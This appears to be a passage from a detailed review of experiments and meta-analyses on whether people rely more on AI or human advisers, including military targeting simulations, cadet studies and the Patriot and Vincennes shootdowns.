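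To see how much this matters, suppose people switched in exactly 23% of rounds for both kinds of adviser. The comparison group would contain 40,255 rounds with human advice and 10,002 with none, so its switching rate would be

0.23 × 40,255 / 50,257 ≈ 0.184

AI advice would then appear to lead by 4.6 points even if the real difference were zero. The lead in the regression is almost exactly that size, so people probably relied on human and AI advisers about equally overall.

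A larger gap appeared among people who identified all five practice pictures correctly. They switched in about 24% of rounds with an extensively tested human, 20% with an extensively tested AI and 16% with an AI still in testing. It makes sense for people who are good at the task to take less advice, and they did take less from the AI than people who had done badly in practice. But people switched about equally often with the extensively tested human, however well they had done in practice. This is the experiment's best sign that people rely more on humans than on AI, although it comes from one subgroup and could partly be chance.

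Harder pictures increased switching by 3.5 points for AI advice and 4.1 points for human advice. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, difficulty increased reliance on the algorithm slightly more than reliance on people. The two increases here are too close to suggest that difficulty affects reliance on one adviser more than the other.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice. They expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to use it about as much as they should. Psychologists call the overconfidence of people with a little knowledge the Dunning–Kruger effect.

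They scored each participant's background from 0 to 1. Familiarity, meaning how much someone had heard or read about AI, made up two-fifths of the score. Experience, which covered programming and the use of applications that the participant recognised as AI, made up another two-fifths. A two-question quiz made up the rest, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on it. The regressions give these switching rates for AI advice:

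| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures show the expected rise and fall, but the evidence for the fall is weaker than the table suggests. The effect of combined background comes from an equation in which B is the score:

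change in the log-odds of switching = 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. The expression peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so in the range where most people scored, the equation predicts that those with more background are more likely to switch.

The equation gives a switching rate of 20% at a score of 0 and doesn't fall to 16% until a score of about 1. At the highest score in the study, about 0.9, it gives roughly 19%. On this calculation, the most knowledgeable participants switched about as often as the least knowledgeable. The unadjusted switching rates also rise and then fall, but they peak much earlier, at around the average score of 0.22.

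The curve describes AI advice only, so it does not show how background affects the gap between trust in AI and trust in human analysts. People who follow the news about AI may also be more open to advice from a human analyst. If the switching rate for human advice varied with background in the same way, the pattern would not be specific to AI. The same participants also received human advice, so the data could be used to check this.

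Someone who switches may also be correcting a mistake, so a high switching rate does not by itself show automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that people with more AI background switched more wisely. They looked at participants who had done poorly during practice, and counted the rounds in which AI advice led them to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Corrections made up around 50% of these rounds among participants with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. If someone's first answers were no better than guesses, switching blindly would produce about 50%.

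That result fits the idea that knowledge helps people use AI well, but knowledge was not randomly assigned. Participants who knew more about AI may also have been more attentive, or quicker at checking the picture again. People with above-average general trust in AI switched noticeably more often when the algorithm had extensive testing, while testing made little difference to those with below-average trust.

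### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and received a tiny amount of extra credit for taking part.

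The average switching rates show how much the kind of adviser mattered, and how much its training did:

| Group | AI adviser | Human adviser | Extensively tested | Still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Civilians | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Cadets relied on the algorithm 0.4 points more than on the analyst, and civilians relied on it 1 point more. Chance could easily explain both differences. With this many cadets, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points in either direction.

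Cadets switched nearly twice as often for extensively tested advisers as for those still in testing, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The adviser's training made about ten times as much difference as whether it was human. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, although the tested advisers were no more accurate in this experiment.

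The crossover from the larger survey did not reappear. Both the cadets and the young civilians switched most often for the extensively tested AI, rather than the extensively tested human. Only the cadets provide a new test, because the young civilians were part of the 2022 sample.

Cadets took AI advice as readily as human advice, even though more of them disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, more agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. The cadets may have been thinking of AI in general when they gave their opinions, and of aircraft recognition when they chose whether to switch.

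The paper's summary statistics put overall switching at 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, but its comparison of advisers puts it at about half that, 11.6% and 6.5%. The reason for the difference is unclear. If the lower figures leave out the same proportion of switches for each kind of adviser, the true gaps between advisers would be about twice as large, or roughly minus 1 percentage point for cadets and minus 2 for civilians. Both groups would still be relying on the two kinds of adviser almost equally.

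### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Switching rates do not show whether people were right to switch, so the researchers looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where a participant could work out the correct answer from the picture. They counted a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias. This happened in 20 of 516 cases among cadets (3.9%) and 143 of 1,592 among civilians (9.0%).

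Cadets were clearly less likely than civilians to follow the AI when it was wrong, with predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and trust in AI. Adjusting for practice scores was important because cadets got 77% of their practice answers right and civilians 52%, so the difference might otherwise have reflected cadets' greater skill at spotting bad advice.

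The researchers suggest that cadets may have been more careful because of their military education, including training with AI. Their regression gives this only limited support, because AI background did not help predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They were all at an American military academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become widespread.

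Cadets followed wrong AI advice a little less than half as often as civilians did, but much of this difference may come from a general reluctance to change an answer rather than from their attitude to machines. They also changed their answers only about half as often for advisers of any kind, including humans.

Cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at similar rates (44.4% and 45.1%), which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This is the loosest sense of the term, because there is no figure for how often participants rejected correct human advice. The researchers acknowledge that a participant may keep her answer because she is confident in it, not because she distrusts the algorithm. Both groups switched answers about equally often for human and AI advisers, so they probably rejected correct human advice about as often as correct AI advice.

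The percentages may not even measure how often people rejected a correction. The researchers describe an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of cases suggests otherwise. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is

civilians: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

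cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The reported totals, 1,592 and 516, are very close to these. They should have been about half as large if the analysis had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Judging from these counts, the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. That would also explain why the 9.0% and 3.9% are about half of what the regression predicts for rounds with wrong advice.

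If so, a participant who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Suppose the AI is right in 50 of 100 rounds. A skilled group, whose first answers are right 80% of the time, would already be right in 40 of those 50 rounds, so it would score at least 40% for "aversion" (40 of all 100 rounds) even if it accepted every correction. A group whose first answers are right only half the time would score at least 25%.

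If both groups score 45%, the skilled group has turned down 5 of the 10 corrections it was offered, and the other group has turned down 20 of 25. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, so the two groups' similar scores could hide a large difference in how willing they were to be corrected. The same problem undermines the finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, since most of the apparent rejections may have been agreement.

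### Opposite mistakes in air defence

Real air defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft both by trusting a machine and by trusting each other. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification.

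Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot (The Register, 2004). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that these two incidents made up 18% of Patriot engagements during the combat phase of the war.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat the shootdowns as automation bias. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew clearly trusted the system more than it deserved, but whether that was automation bias depends on whether they had evidence against the computer, and they had very little. The jet's identification signal had failed, the battery lacked one set of codes for checking friendly aircraft, and the equipment that would have connected it to headquarters was still on its way from the United States.

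The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed about 290 people. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

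Aegis did not tell the crew that the plane was an airliner, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. If it had, this would be a clear case of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The ship's equipment also briefly picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from another plane at the airport. The crew did have correct altitude data, which they failed to use.

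Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a rapid descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that the report had settled the captain's decision, because the captain had little time and many other signs pointed to an attack. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

Neither accident is a fair test of whether people prefer human or machine advice. No analyst told the Patriot crew that the supposed missile was a Tornado, and the officer on the Vincennes did not compare his colleagues' reports with the altitude on his screen. Kahn and colleagues also point out that the two services used similar systems differently. The Army's training encouraged Patriot crews to rely on automation, while the Navy gave sailors a larger part in identifying targets.

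## Robot advice on whether to kill a suspected enemy

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to use a robot's advice to identify a target and then decide whether to fire a missile at it, whereas participants in the aircraft experiment only had to label each plane. The robot's advice was random, but people who disagreed with it usually switched to its answer. As in the staged fire, no participants had a human adviser for comparison.

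### Twelve targets and a second opinion

Participants controlled an imaginary armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a checkmark, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol, answer "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

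The robot then gave its own opinion, which contradicted the participant's in half of the rounds, whether or not she was right. She answered again and rated her confidence a second time. After the robot commented once more, she chose whether to fire or withdraw. Participants never found out whether they had been right.

The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said that it was programmed to process such images, but that it could be wrong and the decision was the participant's. The task was mainly a test of memory, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to resemble real military targeting.

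In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid robot was in the room with 66 of the students and projected on a screen for the other 69. In the second, American adults recruited online each saw one of three robots on their own screens.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
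| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

### What "two-thirds" counts

UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. In the paper, that figure is the share of disagreements in which participants changed their minds, not the share of participants who did. Each participant faced six disagreements, so everyone might have given way in four of them, or two-thirds of the participants might have given way every time and the rest never. An army could deal with the problem by choosing its operators carefully in the second case, but not in the first.

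The robot's advice lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 50% only in the rounds in which the robot disagreed with people. The release also gives the impression that this was the overall drop. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. Across all 12 rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment and from 65% to about 53% in the second.

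In the first experiment, participants evidently had some idea of when their memory had failed them, because they were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. In every 100 disagreements, about 72 of their first answers were right and 28 were wrong. They reversed about 58 answers and ended up with 18 fewer right ones, so they must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. That is 53% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones.

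The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that people reversed 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's finding that they were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones, so the accuracy figure of 41.3% may be too low.

Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, and fell by 8 to 9 points when it disagreed and they kept their answer. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66. Those who switched averaged 49 before the robot spoke and 48 after switching, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced.

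### Human likeness and the reluctance to fire

Physical presence is one possible reason people followed the evacuation robot, but it had no detectable effect on how often students reversed their answers here. They did rate the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent than the projected one.

Human likeness made little difference in the second experiment. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine with no human features did, and 65.1% when the same machine showed its opinion in a text box. The slightly higher rates for the two talking versions may have come more from conversation than from a human appearance.

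Whether people first answered "ally" or "enemy" mattered more. In the researchers' statistical models, when the first answer was "enemy", the odds of reversing the identification were about 1.6 times as high as when it was "ally", and the odds of going against the first answer in the decision to fire or withdraw were more than twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back.

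This asymmetry does not require people to trust the robot less when it recommends killing. Suppose a participant considers killing civilians twice as bad as letting enemies escape. She should fire only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the target is an enemy, because at exactly two-thirds the expected harms are equal:

1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1

If a participant first answers "enemy" and the robot's disagreement leaves her 45% sure that the target is an enemy, she withdraws, and the researchers count a reversal. If she first answers "ally" and the robot's disagreement leaves her 55% sure that the target is an enemy, she also withdraws, but the researchers count no reversal because she has kept to her first answer. The robot may have changed her beliefs by the same amount in both cases. She would treat a human adviser's opinion the same way.

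That explains the decision to fire better than it explains the identification, because the consequences of a mistake don't affect which symbol a photograph contained. Participants may not have kept the two questions separate, or they may have remembered one symbol better than the other.

### When deferring is reasonable

The robot was right only half the time, so participants who gave its opinion any weight trusted it too much. It is harder to say whether participants made poor use of what they knew.

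Suppose a participant thinks her first answer has a 55% chance of being right and believes that the robot is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the robot is right when the two disagree follows from the same calculation as for the convoy's map and officer:

(0.60 × 0.45) / (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55

She should switch, even though she thinks the robot is only a little better than chance. In another round she remembers the photograph well and is 80% sure. The chance that the robot is right is now about 27%, so she should keep her answer. People's choices roughly fit this pattern, since those who switched had been less confident than those who kept their answers. But a confidence rating of 49 on this scale does not mean a 49% chance of being right, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people switched at the right level of confidence.

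If mistaking an ally for an enemy is as bad as mistaking an enemy for an ally, someone who must choose between the two does best to pick the likelier answer, however high the stakes. High stakes are a good reason to look again, wait or ask someone else, but participants could do none of these. A real drone crew often could, which might make deferring to a machine much less reasonable.

The students' loss of accuracy shows that they gave up some answers that were better than guesses. Someone who remembered the symbol perfectly in 44 rounds out of 100 and guessed in the other 56 would be right 72% of the time, as the students were. If she followed the robot whenever she was guessing, she would reverse her answer in 56% of the rounds where it disagreed, which is also close to what the students did. But she would lose no accuracy, because the robot's random advice is as good as a guess.

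Following the robot could still have been reasonable if participants had grounds to think it was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 and their own at 2.9 on a five-point scale from "terrible" to "perfect". But they gave these ratings after the task, and some may have decided the robot was good because they had followed its advice. Their other grounds were weak. The researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would help, it said it was built to process such images, and it had agreed with them in a practice round.

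Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That would have been difficult. A participant who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to agree with her in

0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10 ≈ 68%

of rounds, or about eight out of 12. The random robot agreed in six. If she thought she was right only 55% of the time, she would expect the excellent robot to agree in 54% of rounds, which is between six and seven out of 12. She could hardly tell the two robots apart.

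If the robot had really been right 90% of the time, it would have been right in 78% of its disagreements with the average student. The students would then have been wrong to keep their own answer in as many as 42% of disagreements, and a researcher could have described the same behaviour as too little trust. The experiments tested only one level of reliability, so they do not show whether people would follow a good robot more often than a useless one. They do show that a confident-sounding machine can easily mislead people who cannot check its advice.

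### Robot and human advisers in a war dilemma

People might have deferred just as often to a human partner who introduced himself the same way. In the aircraft experiment, participants relied on human analysts and algorithms about equally. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot with a human on a different life-and-death question, how many civilians to sacrifice to save soldiers.

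Sixty-two US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months in a simulated command centre. For 41 cadets the assistant was a robot with a humanlike head, and for 21 it was a person who provided the same support. The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save all the civilians but cause about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians would save all the soldiers but cause about 4 million. The other three were compromises.

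After each cadet had chosen, a robot or human assistant recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers (49%), as did ten of the 21 with a human (48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the cadets who had changed their answers the first time, 18 of the 20 with a robot and all ten with a human did so again.

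The trust gap was only about 1 percentage point, in the robot's favour. With so few cadets, though, the results are compatible with a gap of about 25 points in either direction. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so the study also can't rule out that some cadets changed their answers because they had thought about it for longer. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether cadets trusted either adviser too much.

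A much larger study points towards distrust of machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants became less averse when the system explained its recommendations. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, both experiments compared the AI with human analysts, and the preference for the analysts shrank when the AI showed its source data.

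These participants had military experience and used a realistic system, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants were students and members of the public trying to remember symbols. Both groups seem to have been wary of advice that could kill civilians. People may behave differently again in war. The Israeli study mentions reports that, early in the Gaza war, many operators approved targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Such quick approval suggests heavy reliance on the system, but it does not show that the operators would have checked a human analyst's suggestions more carefully.

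### What officers and cadets say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied which features of military AI make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the military educates many of its future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes the method, known as a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine features at random, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each feature separately:

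| Change in the description | Change in trust, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.3 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.2 |

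The result for protection could be due to chance. Full autonomy lowered trust most when the technology carried out strikes. But officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology that shared control with a human, so more human control did not always increase trust. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

Lushenko did not ask officers how much they would trust a human unit with the same record. Officers would presumably also lose trust in an artillery crew that killed a thousand civilians, and might want international law to constrain it too. The large effect of civilian deaths may therefore have little to do with AI. The question about autonomy is more specific to machines, but officers might also dislike human subordinates choosing targets without supervision.

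Younger people training to become officers seem more trusting. Nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme at American universities, took the same survey in November 2023. *Trust but verify*, an article by Lushenko for the Modern War Institute, reports that they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed greatly to the mission.

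All of these ratings are attitudes, and officers may approve of a technology they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment that varied whether an AI worked on tactics or strategy, and whether a human or a machine supervised it. Officers trusted the AI least when it decided strategy under machine supervision, with trust 18.8% lower than in a group that read no such details. When it made tactical decisions under machine supervision, they supported its use more than they trusted it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss a possible reason, which is that military leaders have told officers they need AI to stay ahead of their enemies.

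An officer who gives an AI two points out of five might therefore still use it, and might defer to it when it contradicts her. But the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes simulations that recorded people's choices about lethal force rather than their opinions. The results suggest that people working with an AI system sometimes ignore its information.

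## What pooled studies say about competence, risk and control

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting their results to a common scale, such as the effect size d, and averaging them, giving more weight to more precise results. Researchers can also sort the experiments into groups, for example by whether the machine was a robot, and compare the groups' averages.

Comparing groups of experiments gives weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. An experimenter can randomly assign people to a human or a machine, but nobody randomly assigns experiments to study robots or software. If most robot experiments are about restaurants and most software experiments are about banks, a difference between their averages may come from the setting rather than the type of machine.

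### Three sets of averages

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI compared with humans. They analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, covering feelings, judgements and behaviour. The average effect was d = −0.21, where a negative value means that people favoured the human.

To see how small this difference is, pick one rating of a human and one rating of a machine at random. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of either set. The chance that the human has the higher rating is

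Φ(0.21 / √2) ≈ Φ(0.15) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If people had no preference, the chance would be 50%. The 56% is not the share of people who prefer the human, because a group in which everyone slightly preferred the human could produce the same average.

Results varied widely around this average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the team's page of full results, gives an expected range of −1.20 to 0.78 for a new comparison of the same general kind. At −1.20, the human would get the higher rating 80% of the time, and at 0.78 only 29%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the machine.

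Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain this variation. They pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, that compared people's preferences for AI and humans in a specific context. Their Capability–Personalization Framework predicts that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. The average effect was 0.27 in AI's favour where both conditions held and 0.50 in the human's favour elsewhere. By the same calculation as before, a random rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human 58% of the time in the first case and lower 64% of the time in the second.

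MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets. They resist it more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

The strictest inclusion rule belongs to Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They accepted only studies in which the human and the machine performed the task equally well and participants interacted with one of them, either in reality or in imagination. They found 162 such studies and could pool 146. They also calculated a separate average for each of 23 kinds of response, including these four:

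| Response | Average effect (negative favours the human) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |

People liked the machines less and thought them less competent, but relied on them about as much. The team calculated that the results for behaviour were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For self-reported trust, the ratio was only about three, so a small difference is still possible. People were also considerably less generous and helpful towards machines (−0.65), which is consistent with the games in which players expected a machine to cooperate and then exploited it.

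The simple average of the four effects in the table is −0.23, close to the −0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found, even though the two measures of trust are much nearer to zero. A meta-analysis that mixes liking, competence and trust can therefore find a moderate preference for humans when people trust humans and machines almost equally, which may explain their result.

The meta-analyses are not independent, because teams pooling research on the same question draw on many of the same experiments. The supplement by Qin and colleagues lists the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, and both early convoy studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes representing over 119,000 people and also found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but it is not fully separate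 evidence.

### Perceived competence

In the analysis by Qin and colleagues, perceived competence differs between studies. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personal treatment. The participants in the original experiments did not provide these ratings. The coders may have rated AI as less capable in fields where they knew people distrusted it, which would make the framework look more successful than it is.

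After removing eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found these averages:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Capability makes a large difference in the first column and almost none in the second. A need for personal treatment matters only when the AI seems capable, because people prefer the human either way when it seems less capable. The figure for capable AI in personal tasks is the least reliable of the four, since it comes from only 14 samples. The overall pattern held when the team left out the lower-quality studies.

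Qin and colleagues also tried replacing either dimension with ratings of how analytical or emotional a task was. None of the combinations significantly predicted when people would prefer AI. Castelo and colleagues had found that people use algorithms less for subjective tasks. But in the data Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the averages were −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

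Zehnle and colleagues sorted the effects by how well the AI performed compared with the human. The average effect was −0.53 when the AI was worse, −0.23 when it was equal and −0.11 when it was better. These averages cover just over a third of the effects, because the rest were not classified by relative performance.

The average effect also depended on the human's expertise. It was −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was someone without expertise. Four-fifths of the effects came from comparisons with an expert, so much of the general preference for humans may be a preference for experts.

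People weigh signs of expertise in human advisers too. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 participants. Information that suggested how good the advice was was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice.

All of these comparisons are between studies, except where the original experimenters varied competence themselves. The aircraft experimenters did this by describing some advisers as extensively tested, and Schaap and colleagues by varying the profits that a human expert and an algorithm offered.

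Gabi Schaap argues in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) that earlier research often gave people an unfair choice, such as between a doctor with human empathy and a robot good at calculations. His team's scenarios in *The ABC of ADM* introduce the human and the machine in the same words, except that one is called an "expert" and the other an "algorithm". Each is trained to predict how likely an investment is to make a profit, using data on other transactions and the stock market.

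In the later experiments, participants saw the two options side by side. In the imaginary investment, the average answers on the seven-point scale, where lower numbers favour the expert, were:

| | Expert offers 3% | Expert offers 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm offers 3% | 3.38 | 1.78 |
| Algorithm offers 21% | 6.20 | 3.64 |

When one option was more profitable, people chose it almost equally strongly whether it was the human expert or the machine. When profits were equal, they leaned slightly towards the expert.

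Schaap and colleagues then gave 210 new participants £1 each to invest and told them they might make a profit or a loss. The average answer was 4.09, almost exactly neutral, with higher numbers favouring the algorithm and lower numbers the expert. Increasing the algorithm's expected profit from 3% to 21% raised the average from 3.07 to 5.11, while the same increase for the expert lowered it from 4.99 to 3.14.

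The researchers assigned the profits at random, so the profits must have caused these differences. The experiment is good evidence that people will use a machine when they expect to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about danger, because participants could lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them.

A third experiment did find a preference for the human. It asked 210 people to imagine using a dating service, where an expert and an algorithm each offered a match with either 75% or 95% accuracy. People again moved towards the more accurate option, but the overall average was 3.5, slightly on the expert's side (d = −0.23). This effect is about the size of the pooled average that Zehnle and colleagues found.

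### Severity of risk

Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for tasks with minor ones. Chance could explain the difference. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that people trust machines less when more is at stake.

The human's expertise could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that all of the serious tasks compared the machine with an expert, but only 70% of the minor ones did, which would fit the overall share of about 80%. Using the averages for experts and non-experts, the expected results would be

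serious tasks: −0.27

minor tasks: 0.7 × (−0.27) + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ −0.19

These figures are close to the real ones, although this calculation assumes that severity makes no difference at all.

The averages for particular fields vary more. The preference for humans was strongest in transport (−0.80), followed by law and public safety (−0.45), and was only −0.12 in business operations and management. But the transport figure comes from only seven effects, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.5. The average in healthcare, where mistakes can also kill, was only −0.19, so the severity of mistakes cannot fully explain the differences between fields.

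A meta-analysis described by the American Marketing Association points in the same direction as the transport result. People's preference for human advice weakened when a decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little relevance to them. Personal relevance is different from severity, though, since a fatal crash in another country is severe but distant.

A few experiments have varied danger directly. In the convoy study by Lyons and Stokes, people followed the human less on riskier routes, the opposite of what the pooled averages suggest. In the swerving-car scenario of Hidalgo and colleagues, the gap in perceived harm was smaller when the victim was a dog. The first study measured reliance and the second measured judgements after an accident, so they do not directly contradict each other. The researchers did not tell participants in either study that the human and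 the machine were equally likely to fail.

### Control over the outcome

In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, people's average response was −0.28 to AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 to AI with limited autonomy. This difference of 0.23 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the studies of AI with limited autonomy may also differ in other ways. For example, when a doctor uses software to help with a diagnosis, the patient may respond well because the doctor is still there, even though the patient has no more control than before.

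Li and colleagues distinguish advisory AI, which makes recommendations, from performative AI, which makes and carries out decisions. They expected people to accept performative AI less readily because it takes away their authority and may make them feel replaceable. In their analysis, which is again a comparison between studies, the AI's role was one of four characteristics that significantly influenced acceptance, along with its capability, its range of expertise and how human it seemed.

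Schaap and colleagues randomised whether the human and the machine each left the final say to the participant. With the imaginary investment, control had a small effect on people's choices, and with the real £1 it had no detectable effect. In the dating experiment, it mattered more than accuracy:

| | Expert leaves the final say to the participant | Expert decides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm leaves the final say to the participant | 3.10 | 5.55 |
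| Algorithm decides | 2.22 | 3.11 |

People strongly preferred whichever matchmaker let them decide, whether it was a human or an algorithm. When both offered the same control, people's slight preference for the human was nearly the same with control (3.10) as without it (3.11).

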